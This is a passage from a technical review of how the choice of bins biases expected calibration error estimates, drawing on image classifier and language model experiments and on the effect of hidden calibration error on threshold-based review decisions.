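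The best number of bins for a particular model may be well above or below the rule, because the two terms are usually off by different factors. If a model is overconfident at every level, cancellation removes nothing and a single bin gives the least noise. If most predictions fall in the bin where the gap changes sign, cancellation can remove much more than in the evenly spread case, and finer bins are worth some extra noise.

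The bound is also too loose to serve as a margin of error. At 10,000 cases, even with the best number of bins, it guarantees only that binned ECE is wrong by no more than 0.12 on average, which is far more than the total error of most recalibrated models. Futami and Fujisawa's experiments show that a related bound, for recalibration that reuses the training data, is similarly loose. For a classifier of handwritten digits, the bound was 0.144 and the measured error was about 0.006.

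*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* tests the rule on four pretrained models that judge whether a product review is positive or negative, using samples of 100 to 10,000 drawn from 50,000 Amazon reviews. It compares the squared binned error on each sample with a noise-corrected estimate from all 50,000 reviews. Ten bins worked well for two of the models but gave inconsistent results for the other two. The cube-root rule also left a noticeable bias for those two, while with √*n* bins the estimates gradually approached the estimate from all 50,000 reviews as the samples grew.

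The researchers also tried *n*/20 bins, but the estimate stayed too high at every sample size. As the noise formula predicts, the noise does not shrink as the test set grows, because each bin still holds about 20 cases. For the perfectly calibrated model with evenly spread confidences, the expected squared error would stay near 0.008, or 0.09 after taking the square root.

The reference value in this experiment is also estimated from bins, so it could miss very fine miscalibration. In the paper's simulations with a known calibration curve, ten bins failed when the curve oscillated quickly. Estimates using the cube-root and square-root rules approached the true error but needed much larger samples as the curve became more complicated.

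### Bins and the strength of the signal

Kipnis approaches the number of bins through a different question: how finely can an evaluator divide the data and still tell a miscalibrated model from a calibrated one? The setting is again a model that forecasts a quantity. When the signal is small, the signal-to-noise ratio of the best test is approximately

$$u \approx \frac{n\,\varepsilon^2}{\sqrt{2N}}$$

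where *N* is the number of bins and ε is the calibration error that remains visible after binning. A ratio of 2 means that the probabilities of a false alarm and of a missed error add up to about 32%. At a ratio of 4 they add up to less than 5%.

Once the bins are narrow enough to reveal the error, adding more only lowers the ratio. Kipnis therefore recommends the largest number of bins that still keeps the total risk *R* of a wrong verdict below a chosen limit. Writing Φ<sup>−1</sup> for the inverse of the normal distribution function, this number is

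$$N_{\max} = \left\lfloor \frac{n^2\varepsilon^4}{8\,[\Phi^{-1}(1-R/2)]^2} \right\rfloor$$

In the earlier example of a wave with 50 cycles, the error is 0.127. With 5,000 test cases and a total risk of 10%, the formula gives 303 bins, while *n*<sup>1/3</sup> gives only 17.

Much of that difference comes from the constant that the plain cube-root rule leaves out. The wave's slope reaches about 63, and for a classifier with a calibration curve that steep, Futami and Fujisawa's bound would give nearly 400 bins for the same 5,000 cases. The cube-root rule therefore describes how the number of bins should grow with the data, but the right constant depends on how steep the curve is, which the evaluator doesn't know.

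Kipnis's formula is also very sensitive to the size of the error. To detect an error of 0.05 with 5,000 cases and the same risk, the evaluator could use only about 7 bins. This limit grows with the square of the sample size, so with 50,000 cases it would be about 720. These figures don't carry over directly to binned ECE for classifiers, where the noise in a bin depends on how confident its predictions are, but they show why large test sets allow much finer bins.

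### Is binned ECE usually too low or too high?

Researchers disagree about the usual direction of the bias in binned ECE. Futami and Fujisawa write that earlier studies had only shown that ECE underestimates the true error, and they cite Kumar and colleagues for this. Two years later, Berta and colleagues say that binned ECE tends to overestimate the error. They attribute this to using the same outcomes both to estimate each bin's accuracy and to measure the distance from it, so that chance errors in the estimated accuracy count as miscalibration.

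Berta and colleagues support this with a benchmark in which the true error is known. They used 176 two-class models trained on 22 tabular datasets, such as census and bank records. For each model, they fitted a calibration curve to a separate set of real outcomes and treated that curve as the truth. They then drew new outcomes from the curve three times and compared each draw's binned ECE with the true L1 error. With 15 equal-width bins, binned ECE was too high in 88% of the draws, and the median estimate was 1.33 times the true error. With 15 equal-mass bins, the corresponding figures were 75% and 1.21.

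This is good evidence about the kind of model and test set in the benchmark. The test sets had between 947 and 9,632 cases, with a median of about 3,400, for which the cube-root rule gives 15 bins. The median true error was 0.012. On a test set of 3,400 cases, a perfectly calibrated model whose predictions have 90% confidence would get a binned ECE of about 0.016 with 15 equal-mass bins. Noise alone could therefore be larger than the true error, and overestimation was in fact strongest for the best-calibrated models.

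The benchmark provides less evidence about fine miscalibration. The method learned each curve from at most 10,000 cases, so it could easily miss rapid reversals between overconfidence and underconfidence, if real models have them. Berta and colleagues warn that noise could also make the learned curves rougher than the real ones. They note that many of the models were well calibrated, so the results mostly describe small errors.

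Kumar and colleagues claim that binning underestimates the error, but *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) points out that this claim is about unlimited data. It therefore doesn't conflict with the benchmark. Berta and colleagues also call binned ECE inconsistent, so it need not approach the true error as the test set grows.

The same model can show both biases. Suppose that its accuracy is around 90%, and that in each of 15 equal-mass bins half of the predictions are underconfident by three percentage points and half are overconfident by one. The true L1 error is 0.020, but cancellation reduces the average gap in each bin to 0.010. The expected binned ECE then depends on the size of the test set:

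| Test cases | Expected binned ECE | True L1 error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.030 | 0.020 |
| 10,000 | 0.013 | 0.020 |
| 100,000 | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.010 | 0.020 |

Binned ECE overstates the error by half at 1,000 cases, is about right at 2,600 and understates it by half at 100,000. At 2,600 cases the two biases happen to cancel, and for a different model they would cancel at a different test-set size. If the model were overconfident at every confidence level, binned ECE would never fall below the true error on average, at any test-set size.

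The noise formula can show which bias could matter for a published figure. With 15 equal-mass bins and confidences around 90%, noise contributes at most about 0.009 at 10,000 cases and 0.003 at 100,000. A perfectly calibrated model tested on 10,000 cases could therefore produce an ECE of nearly 0.01. Noise can explain very little of an ECE of 0.01 from a million cases, so the true error is unlikely to be much lower, though it could be higher.

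## How much does the measured error of trained models change with the bins?

If wide bins hide part of a model's error, dividing the same test set into finer bins should reveal it. But finer bins also add sampling noise, which can raise binned ECE even when the wide bins hid nothing. To interpret experiments on trained networks, we therefore need to estimate how much of the rise is due to noise.

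### The ImageNet experiment

The best-known result is from 2019, when Kumar and colleagues tested VGG16, an image classifier with 64.3% accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. They used 20,000 of the 50,000 validation images to recalibrate the model by Platt scaling, and 5,000 to choose bin edges that gave each bin an equal number of predictions. They then measured the L2 error of the top-label confidence on the remaining 25,000 images, using different numbers of bins.

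The measured error rose with the number of bins. It was about 0.02 with 15 bins, and the researchers concluded that the real error was at least twice as high. They found the rise statistically significant, using 90% confidence intervals from 1,000 bootstrap resamples, which are new test sets drawn at random from the original one. They saw the same pattern on ImageNet with the L1 error, for both equal-mass and equal-width bins.

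The results were less clear on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The L2 error again rose with the number of bins, but the L1 results were inconclusive because the error bars were too wide. The test set had only 8,000 images, and the model was right on 93.1% of them, so there was much less error to measure.

The paper does not specify whether these measurements were corrected for noise. Elsewhere it describes two estimators: a plug-in estimator, which uses the measured gap in each bin as it is, and a debiased estimator, which subtracts an estimate of the noise. With *K* bins and *n* test cases, the plug-in estimate of the squared error contains noise of about

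$$\frac{K \times \text{mean of } p(1-p)}{n}$$

where *p* is the probability that a prediction is right. For a model with 64.3% accuracy, the mean of *p*(1 − *p*) is at most 0.23, which would require every prediction to be equally likely to be right. A value near 0.15 is more plausible, because some images are much easier than others. Suppose that the plug-in estimate is 0.020 with 15 bins and that finer bins reveal no additional error. Noise alone would then raise the estimate as follows:

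| Bins | L2 error if mean *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.15 | L2 error if mean *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.23 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 50 | 0.025 | 0.027 |
| 100 | 0.030 | 0.034 |
| 150 | 0.035 | 0.041 |
| 200 | 0.039 | 0.046 |

Noise could account for half or more of the reported doubling with 100 bins, and for all of it with somewhere between 145 and 215 bins. The bootstrap intervals don't correct for this noise. Each resample keeps the chance gaps in the original test set and adds new ones, so the intervals form around a value that is already too high. A statistically significant rise in the plug-in estimate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the true error rose.

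The earlier smoothness assumption gives another reason to doubt that the whole rise was hidden error. Suppose the calibration gap changes by at most one point per point of confidence, and predictions are spread evenly across each bin, which is 1/15 wide. The standard deviation of the gap inside a bin is then at most 0.019. With a binned error of 0.020, the true L2 error is at most about 0.028. For it to reach 0.04, the calibration curve would have to be rougher or the bins wider. Some of the equal-mass bins may well have been wider, so this is only a rough check.

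If the researchers used the debiased estimator, the objection about noise mostly disappears, and the experiment is strong evidence that 15 bins missed at least half of the error. Their code and data are public, so someone could settle the question by repeating the measurement with and without debiasing.

The CIFAR-10 results need the same check. With 8,000 images and 93.1% accuracy, noise could give a perfectly calibrated model a plug-in L2 error of up to 0.011 with 15 bins and 0.028 with 100. In a separate CIFAR-10 experiment, Kumar and colleagues found that the debiased estimates were much closer to the reference value than the plug-in estimates, especially with many bins or few images.

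The earlier experiment on Amazon reviews is less affected by noise because its reference value was corrected for it. Its mixed results for ten bins suggest that the effect of the bins varies considerably between models, even on the same task.

### Simulations with a known true error

In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, a team at Google used simulations in which the true error could be calculated. They started from the published outputs of ten networks of four designs, trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or ImageNet. For each network, they fitted one smooth curve to the distribution of its top-label confidences and another to its accuracy at each confidence. They then generated 1,000 artificial test sets from each pair of curves, at a range of sizes, and compared the average measured L2 error with the true one.

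As the theory predicts, binned ECE could be too high or too low, and the best number of bins increased with the size of the test set. Equal-mass bins consistently gave more accurate estimates than equal-width bins. The difference was larger on the CIFAR datasets, where most predictions fell in the top equal-width bin.

Overestimation was worst for perfectly calibrated models. With 5,000 test cases and equal-width bins, the measured error of such a model could still be 0.02. With 200 cases, a measured error of 0.12 could correspond to a true error of 0.05 or 0.08, depending on how the confidences were distributed.

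The published curves also give an example of underestimated error. For ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, the fitted accuracy is about 66% at a confidence of 0.94 and 95% at 0.9999. With 15 equal-width bins, both confidences fall in the top bin. Integrating over the fitted curves gives a true L2 error of about 0.107, but the standard measure averaged 0.084 in the simulations, about a fifth too low.

Almost none of this loss comes from opposite errors cancelling, because the fitted curve is overconfident at nearly every confidence the model produces. Binning would therefore barely reduce the curve's L1 error, which is about 0.058.

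The simulations provide little evidence about cancellation in general. According to the published parameters, all ten fitted curves are overconfident at every confidence above about 0.56. They describe networks before recalibration, when overconfidence was widespread, but cancellation is more likely after recalibration. The curves are also smooth and always rising, so they omit any fine ripples that real networks might have. They do not match the real networks exactly either. On CIFAR-10, the average simulated ECE was 1.4 to 2.4 percentage points higher than the ECE of the original outputs.

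The researchers also asked whether a biased measure leads people to choose the wrong recalibration method. For each of 10 networks, they compared temperature scaling, histogram binning and isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function to the held-out data. Their reference choice was the method with the lowest error according to fitted curves. Choosing by standard binned ECE gave the same method for 3 networks. Choosing by the team's own measure, which keeps adding equal-mass bins as long as accuracy rises from bin to bin, gave the same method for 7.

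A random choice among three methods would match the reference for 3.3 of the ten networks on average, so the standard measure did no better than chance. But ten networks is a small sample. For four of them, only one of the two measures matched the reference, and it was the new measure each time. If the measures were equally good, the same one would match in all four cases about one time in eight. The comparison may also favor the new measure, because that measure and the reference both assume that accuracy rises with confidence. And the comparison only counts matches, so it doesn't show how much worse calibration would be after a wrong choice.

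Another simulation tested how many cases are needed to detect miscalibration, allowing false alarms 5% of the time. Detecting an error of 0.02 took more than 10,000 cases, and with fewer than 500 cases the error had to exceed 0.10 to be detected reliably. The simulated models were overconfident at every level, which is the easiest situation for binned measures because there is no underconfidence to cancel the overconfidence within a bin. However, the confidences were spread evenly from 0 to 1, which made outcomes noisier than they would be for a classifier that is usually right, so such a classifier might need fewer cases.

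### What the top bin can contain

A model can have a low average error and still be severely overconfident in a narrow range of confidence. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a DenseNet image classifier that was right on 95.3% of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Between confidences of 0.9 and 1.0, usually the top bin when there are ten of equal width, its mean confidence and accuracy differed by 2.15 percentage points. But predictions with confidence between 0.90 and 0.91 were right only half the time, and those between 0.90 and 0.96 were right less than 73% of the time.

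Chance is unlikely to explain such large gaps. Even if the narrowest range held only 20 predictions, a calibrated model would almost never get half of them wrong. The bin average was small because most predictions had confidences above 0.98, where the model was much better calibrated.

This problem is different from cancellation. If the model was overconfident throughout the top bin, the L1 error for that bin was correct, and the predictions between 0.90 and 0.96 contributed to it in proportion to their number, which was too small to affect the average much. A plot of accuracy against confidence with narrower bins would reveal them, but a more accurate estimate of ECE would not. Ding and colleagues infer from the mixed signs of the gaps in different bins that cancellation also happens in practice.

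They then proposed adaptive bins, which are narrow where there are many predictions and wide where there are few. On several temperature-scaled networks, this method produced an average of 12.6 bins for CIFAR-10 and 21.2 for CIFAR-100, compared with the usual 10. ECE was generally slightly higher with the adaptive bins. In a test on heart scans, the difference was almost zero.

These results are evidence against the idea that ordinary binning hides a large part of the average error, but the test was not very demanding. The paper's formula requires about 4,100 predictions for an adaptive bin 0.01 wide. A test set of 10,000 images can fill at most two such bins, so errors that change sign over shorter ranges near the top of the confidence scale would stay hidden.

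### When the order of models changes

Researchers often use ECE to compare models, so it matters whether the number of bins changes the models' ranking. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga et al., 2021) examined this as part of a study of 180 image classifiers. Its main ImageNet results used 100 equal-mass bins on 80% of the validation set (40,000 images, or 400 per bin).

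One study compared networks from the BiT family, which differ in size and in the amount and length of their initial training. After temperature scaling, ECE had a nearly linear relationship with classification error rate, but the direction of that relationship depended on the number of bins. The more accurate networks could therefore appear either better or worse calibrated than the less accurate ones.

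Adding bins increases sampling noise, which raises the ECE of inaccurate models more than that of accurate ones. A prediction with a 90% chance of being right has a less variable outcome than one with a 70% chance, so accurate models have less noise in each bin. Minderer and colleagues show that the correlation between a model's confidence and its correctness reduces the noise further.

Suppose two perfectly calibrated models, one with confidences close to 0.9 and the other with confidences close to 0.7, are each tested on 40,000 images. With 15 equal-mass bins, their expected ECEs are about 0.005 and 0.007. With 100 bins, they are 0.012 and 0.018, so the apparent difference grows from about 0.002 to 0.006. After temperature scaling, a small BiT model had an ECE between 0.018 and 0.019, and a larger one between 0.024 and 0.031, depending on the pretraining data. A spurious difference of 0.006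 is large enough to matter when comparing models like these.

Minderer and colleagues recommend considering accuracy and calibration together. Changing the version of ECE rarely changed which models had no competitor that was both more accurate and better calibrated, even when it changed the ranking by ECE alone.

A more recent study found even stronger reversals. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction*, saved networks at many points during training, applied temperature scaling and ranked them by ECE on 5,000 CIFAR-100 images. They compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for exactly opposite ones. With equal-width bins, the results were:

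| Numbers of bins compared | Snapshots of one network design | Snapshots of nine designs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 20 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| 20 and 2,000 | −0.01 | 0.67 |
| 5 and 2,000 | −0.29 | 0.62 |

Among networks of a single design, changing from 5 to 2,000 bins partly reversed their ranking by measured error. But across nine designs, the rankings still agreed fairly well, probably because the networks differed more from each other.

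The comparison with 2,000 bins is also poor evidence that 5 bins hide miscalibration. With 5,000 images, 2,000 bins hold an average of only 2.5 predictions each, so most of the measured error is noise. The 2,000-bin ECE had a correlation of 0.97 with the classification error rate, so it ranked the networks almost entirely by accuracy. The comparison between 5 and 20 bins is more relevant to normal practice. With a correlation of 0.66, two snapshots can easily swap ranks, although noise probably contributes to that too.

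Lu and colleagues interpret the reversals differently. They argue that small samples explain only part of the instability, because binned ECE can favor a model that reports less accurate probabilities than it could. For example, a model that gives every case the same average probability puts all cases in one bin, so its ECE is less noisy than that of a model that reports the correct probability for each case. They propose squared measures without this incentive. One of them, which scores the probability of every class, had a correlation of 0.90 between its results with 5 bins and with 2,000 bins for the single design.

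That stability arises partly because the measure reflects more than calibration. For a calibrated model, its expected value is proportional to the Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted probabilities and outcomes. The Brier score also depends on how well a model separates easy cases from hard ones. A stable ranking by this measure can therefore help in choosing a good predictor, but it does not show how much calibration error the wider bins missed.

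### Recent results for language models

Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked language models to state their confidence as a whole number on different scales and calculated ECE on 1,000 MMLU questions. For GPT-5.2 on the usual scale from 0 to 100, the paper's table gives an ECE of 0.082 with 10 bins, 0.095 with 15 and 0.102 with 20, an increase of 24%. The paper's text gives the change on this scale as 13%, the figure mentioned earlier. On a scale from 0 to 20, ECE rose from 0.051 to 0.058, or about 14%.

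For LLaMA-4-Maverick, an open-weight model from Meta, ECE on the scale from 0 to 100 rose from 0.115 with 10 bins to 0.145 with 20, an increase of 26%. The type of bin mattered more. Replacing ten equal-width bins with ten equal-mass bins lowered ECE from 0.082 to 0.051 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.115 to 0.078 for Maverick.

GPT-5.2 stated a confidence of 95 on about 41% of the questions and was right on 89% of those, so it was overconfident there. It can't be underconfident when it states 100. Putting the 95s and 100s in separate bins can't raise the L1 error, because both groups err in the same direction, so the increase in its error must involve other answers. The three most common confidence values made up 83% of the total, which leaves about 170 questions for all the rest, and small groups like these are very sensitive to chance.

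Ten equal-mass bins should hold 100 answers each, but about 400 answers have the same confidence. The software must either split those answers between bins or make some bins much larger than others.

The number of bins did not affect Dai and Wang's main comparison. With 10, 15 or 20 bins, both models had the lowest ECE on the scale from 0 to 20 and the highest on the scale from 0 to 100. So a comparison of ECEs can hold even when their exact sizes are uncertain.

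In the earlier results for the Laya model and for semantic segmentation, the measured error changed little or not at all with the number of bins, so the ImageNet result does not hold in every case.

The table below lists changes in the measured error. Similar absolute changes can differ greatly in relative terms, since an increase of about 0.02 doubles the error of the recalibrated image classifier but raises GPT-5.2's by only a quarter. The ResNet-110 row compares the 15-bin value with the true error of the fitted curves, while each of the other rows compares measurements on a single test set.

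| Model and source | Test cases | Bins compared | Absolute change | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 on ImageNet, L2 (Kumar and colleagues) | 25,000 | 15 equal-mass and a larger number | at least +0.02, including any noise | at least +100% |
| ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, L2 (*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*) | simulated | 15 equal-width and no binning | +0.023 | +27% |
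| GPT-5.2, scale 0 to 100, L1 (Dai and Wang) | 1,000 | 10 and 20 equal-width | +0.020 | +24% |
| GPT-5.2, scale 0 to 20, L1 (Dai and Wang) | 1,000 | 10 and 20 equal-width | +0.007 | +14% |
| GPT-5.2, scale 0 to 100, L1 (Dai and Wang) | 1,000 | 10 equal-width and 10 equal-mass | −0.031 | −38% |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick, scale 0 to 100, L1 (Dai and Wang) | 1,000 | 10 and 20 equal-width | +0.030 | +26% |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick, scale 0 to 100, L1 (Dai and Wang) | 1,000 | 10 equal-width and 10 equal-mass | −0.037 | −32% |
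| Laya Typed-Decisions, L1 (Nandakishore) | 2,000 | 10, 15 and 20 equal-width | 0 | 0% |

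## When would hidden calibration error change a safety decision?

In most of these comparisons, changing the bins moved the measured error by 0.02 to 0.04. Whether an error of that size is dangerous depends on how people use the model's confidence. With the diagnosis network, for example, the system acts alone above a confidence threshold, and a person handles the rest.

### A threshold inside the top bin

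The model described earlier gives half its predictions a confidence of 0.94 and half 0.98, and is right 96% of the time in both groups. If it processes two million cases and acts alone above 0.97, it handles the million cases at 0.98 by itself. An operator who trusts the stated confidence expects 20,000 errors in those cases, but 40,000 occur. Leaving sampling noise aside, ECE with 15 bins is still 0, because the top bin also contains the million cases that went to a person, and the model's underconfidence on those cancels its overconfidence on the rest.

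Costs determine whether acting alone was the wrong choice. Suppose an error costs 100 units, and a reviewer costs *r* units per case and never makes mistakes. Acting alone at confidence *p* has an expected cost of 100(1 − *p*), so it is cheaper than a review when *p* is above 1 − *r*/100. A review cost of 3 units gives the threshold of 0.97, and other review costs give other thresholds:

| Cost of a review | Threshold | Cases the system handles alone | Errors expected | Errors that occur | Cost of wrong decisions |
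|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 2,000,000 | 80,000 | 80,000 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 40,000 | 1,000,000 (needless reviews) |
| 3 | 0.97 | 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 40,000 | 1,000,000 (missing reviews) |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Acting alone costs an average of 4 units per case at either confidence level, because the model is wrong 4% of the time. If a review costs 3 units, the system still acts alone at 0.98, which costs 1 unit more per case than a review. If a review costs 5 units, the system is right to act alone at 0.98, but because the model is underconfident at 0.94, people review a million cases that it could have handled for 1 unit less each. If a review costs 10 units or 1 unit, the system makes the same, correct choice for both groups, so the hidden error adds no cost.

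Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, prove a general rule for choices between two actions. If *C* is the cost of an error and *t* is the threshold that the costs imply, the rule gives the following loss from miscalibration at confidence *p*:

$$\text{loss}(p) = \begin{cases} C\,\lvert c(p) - t\rvert & \text{if } p \text{ and } c(p) \text{ are on opposite sides of } t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

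They also show that if accuracy never falls as confidence rises, moving the threshold removes this loss without changing the model. In the example with reviews at 3 units, a threshold above 0.98 would send every case to the reviewer, which gives the lowest total loss.

A system can make more errors than expected even when letting it act without review is the right choice. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos et al., 2025) separates two benefits of calibration. "No surprises" means that users suffer the loss they expected, and "no regrets" means that they could not have done better by using the predictions differently. At a threshold of 0.95, the cases with a stated confidence of 0.98 bring a surprise without regret, because errors are twice as common as expected but still too rare to justify review. The surprise can still do harm if, for example, a hospital has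 planned follow-up care for only 20,000 errors.

Wide bins can hide extra errors of this kind only when the threshold falls inside a bin. If an evaluator places a bin edge at the threshold, every bin above it contains only cases that the system handles alone. Overconfidence and underconfidence may still cancel inside those bins, but they also cancel in the total number of errors. With 15 equal-width bins, however, any threshold between 0.933 and 1 falls inside the top bin, and a safety-critical system is likely to have a threshold in that range.

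The operator can also check by counting errors among test cases above the threshold. In 1,000 such cases, a calibrated model would make about 20 errors, give or take four or five, while this model would make about 40. The hidden error is therefore most dangerous when nobody does this count or the threshold isn't known yet, for example when a developer publishes one ECE for a model that hundreds of customers will use with different thresholds.

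### How calibration error limits the loss

When a calibration gap crosses the threshold, *t* lies between *p* and *c*(*p*), so the distance from *c*(*p*) to *t* cannot exceed the gap. Averaged over all cases, the loss is therefore at most *C* times the true L1 error. *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues, 2025) proves this limit for choices between two actions. In the example, the limit is 2 units per case, and the actual loss at thresholds of 0.95 and 0.97 averages 0.5 units over all two million cases.

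This guarantee holds only when the formula uses the true calibration error. If an evaluator uses the 15-bin value of 0 instead, the formula gives a maximum loss of 0, which is wrong at both of those thresholds.

The limit can also be much too pessimistic. Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, describe forecasts of 40% and 60% for events that happen 20% and 80% of the time. The L1 error is 0.2, but someone who takes an umbrella when the forecast is at least 50% would make the same choices with corrected forecasts. Hu and Wu define the calibration decision loss as the largest loss that miscalibration can cause in any decision with payoffs between 0 and 1. They prove that it lies between the square of the true L1 error and twice that error. With an error of 0.02, the worst-case loss is therefore between 0.0004 and 0.04.

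Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested how well ECE predicts the practical benefit of recalibration. They applied six pretrained language models to 14 hate-speech datasets, with 11 decision thresholds representing different weightings of errors. ECE correlated very poorly with the improvement in decisions after recalibration, whereas an estimate from their formula explained 88% of the variation in the benefit of recalibrating with isotonic regression.

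The comparison put ECE at a disadvantage because ECE has the same value at all 11 thresholds. But the formula's estimate used a calibration curve with only 15 equal-mass bins, so 15 bins were enough for a useful estimate once the calculation accounted for the threshold. This evidence comes from content moderation, where an error does modest harm. Thresholds extremely close to 1 could require a much finer curve.

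### Errors near certainty

Small calibration gaps matter most in systems that must almost never fail. Suppose a model states a confidence of 0.9999 and is right 99.9% of the time. The gap is only 0.0009, which is excellent compared with published ECE figures. But in a million cases, the operator expects 100 failures and gets 1,000. If a failure costs 5,000 times as much as a review, the stated confidence implies that skipping the review costs half as much as doing it, on average, when it actually costs five times as much. An equal number of predictions at 0.99 that are right 99.09% of the time would cancel the gap and bring the 15-bin ECE down to 0.

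*Beyond ECE* argues that evaluators should therefore judge a calibration gap relative to the failure rate implied by the model's confidence (1 − confidence). Its calibrated size ratio sums 1/(1 − confidence) over all wrong predictions and divides by the total number of predictions. The ratio is about 1 for a calibrated model and 10 for the model that fails ten times as often as its confidence implies. It is 1.33 for the model with confidences of 0.94 and 0.98, which indicates miscalibration that 15-bin ECE misses.

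The paper also proves that a model with at least one error in *N* cases can have an ECE below 1/*N* and an arbitrarily high ratio. A single wrong prediction with a confidence extremely close to 1 is enough. This is a limited safety argument, because one error in a million cases does the same damage whether the model gave it a chance of one in a thousand or one in a billion. The ratio is more informative when many errors contribute to it, or when someone uses the stated failure rate to justify having no backup.

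Another part of the argument is that many predictions fall into the top bin. This happens when recent language models state their confidence in numbers. Dai and Wang found that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro stated a confidence of 100 for 68.4% of questions across three tests. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol gave almost all of its answers a confidence between 90 and 100, while Anthropic's Fable 5 used a wider range.

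Crowding in the top bin hides calibration error only when some predictions there are overconfident and others are underconfident, so that their errors cancel. Gemini was right on only 79% of the questions where it stated a confidence of 100, and those answers account for about 0.14 of its average ECE of 0.15. In *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL-7B had a mean confidence of 0.999 on 2,000 questions about pictures but was right on 55.6% of them. All of its predictions fell in the top bin, and the average gap between confidence and accuracy there was still 0.44. ECE with few bins still shows that both models are dangerously overconfident.

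### What ECE misses even with perfect measurement

Hidden error is half overconfidence and half underconfidence, and its effect on safety depends on which half lies above the threshold. If the example is reversed, so that the model is right 92% of the time at 0.94 confidence and always right at 0.98, the true L1 error is still 0.02 and 15-bin ECE is still 0. With a threshold of 0.97, the operator then expects 20,000 errors and none occur. The earlier equations for Platt scaling allow either pattern. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that current image models were consistently underconfident on data like their training data.

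Sumler, Devlin and colleagues (2025), in *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, argue that a safety measure should penalize overconfidence more heavily than underconfidence. Their example is a model that judges whether an aircraft can land safely, where confidence in the wrong answer could be fatal and uncertainty would be preferable. Their measure, the entropic calibration difference, is positive for overconfidence and negative for underconfidence, and it gives more weight to gaps at high confidence. For two-class versions of the examples above, it is +0.011 for the dangerous model and −0.011 for the safe one. Removing the absolute value from ECE would not distinguish the two models, because the signed gaps sum to 0 for both with any number of bins.

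ECE is also an average, so it can hide a severe problem in a small share of cases, as it did for the DenseNet classifier. If 1% of predictions have a gap of 0.5 and the rest are calibrated, the true L1 error is only 0.005. In a million cases, 10,000 predictions would have that gap, and if all of them were overconfident, they would include 5,000 more errors than their confidence implies. Overconfidence of 0.005 in every case would also produce 5,000 extra errors, so the average correctly measures the total harm when every error is equally harmful. But an operator who sees only the average would not know that sending 10,000 cases to a reviewer could prevent all of the extra errors.

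Even a perfectly calibrated model can be unsafe for a subgroup. Suppose a million cases all have a confidence of 0.98, and the model is right 99% of the time for 900,000 of them and 89% of the time for the other 100,000. Overall accuracy is exactly 98%, so no number of bins would reveal a problem. Yet the smaller group has 11,000 of the 20,000 errors. If each review adds 3 units of loss and each error adds 100, sending that group to a reviewer would reduce the total loss by 800,000 units, nearly as much as the loss from miscalibration in the earlier example.

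Some evidence suggests that real models have this problem. *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (2021) shows that the usual plots of accuracy against confidence can misrepresent miscalibration by pooling different predicted classes in the same bin. *A Calibration Audit of Confidence in Feed-Forward 3D Reconstruction Models* (2026) tested seven models that reconstruct three-dimensional scenes from images and found that they were most overconfident where they were most confident. A simple correction removed most of the overconfidence for a dataset as a whole but did not work for individual scenes.

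Good calibration on a test set is also weak evidence of good calibration on different kinds of data. In *JUCAL*, Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026) explain that standard recalibration can leave a model overconfident far from its training data and underconfident close to it, even though its average calibration on the validation set looks right. *Beyond Overconfidence* found that recalibration helped less as test images became less like the training data, and in extreme cases made calibration worse.

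A model can have a nearly perfect ECE even when its confidences are useless for deciding which cases need review. Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, replaced every confidence of an ImageNet classifier with a single number, its accuracy on 10,000 held-out images. On 40,000 test images, ECE with 15 bins was 0.18%, compared with 2.59% after temperature scaling. Because every image has the same confidence, any confidence threshold would send either all of them for review or none.

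The trick was visible in the Brier score, which worsened from 0.220 with temperature scaling to 0.275 with the constant confidence. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) uses this score to compare the stated confidence of 15 language models on 200 questions. Several models scored worse than a calibrated random guesser despite reasonable accuracy, and the most accurate model was not the best calibrated.

All of these faults would remain even if evaluators could measure the true calibration error exactly, which suggests that the number of bins is a secondary problem. If a system has a known threshold, the operator can work around the binning problem fairly easily by counting the errors above that threshold. But no count over the whole test set will reveal a weak subgroup or a later change in conditions.

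But wide bins make these other faults worse. In the original example, 15-bin ECE is 0 only because the two confidence levels are equally common. Suppose that after deployment 90% of predictions have a confidence of 0.98, while accuracy at both levels stays at 96%. The 15-bin value rises to 0.016, but the true L1 error is 0.02 before and after the change, and finer bins would have shown it from the start.

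Language models could have a similar problem. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found them more overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones. A test that mixes hard and easy questions can therefore make a model look better calibrated than it will be for a customer who asks only hard ones. Finer bins help if the model gives different confidences for easy and hard questions. Otherwise, the evaluator has to test them separately.

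### Measures that are both testable and useful for decisions

Rossellini and colleagues require a calibration measure to be actionable, meaning a low value guarantees good decisions, and testable, meaning evaluators can estimate it reliably from a finite sample. The true L1 calibration error is actionable but not testable for models with continuous outputs. Ordinary binned ECE is easy to calculate, but a low value does not guarantee good decisions for someone who acts on the model's exact probabilities.

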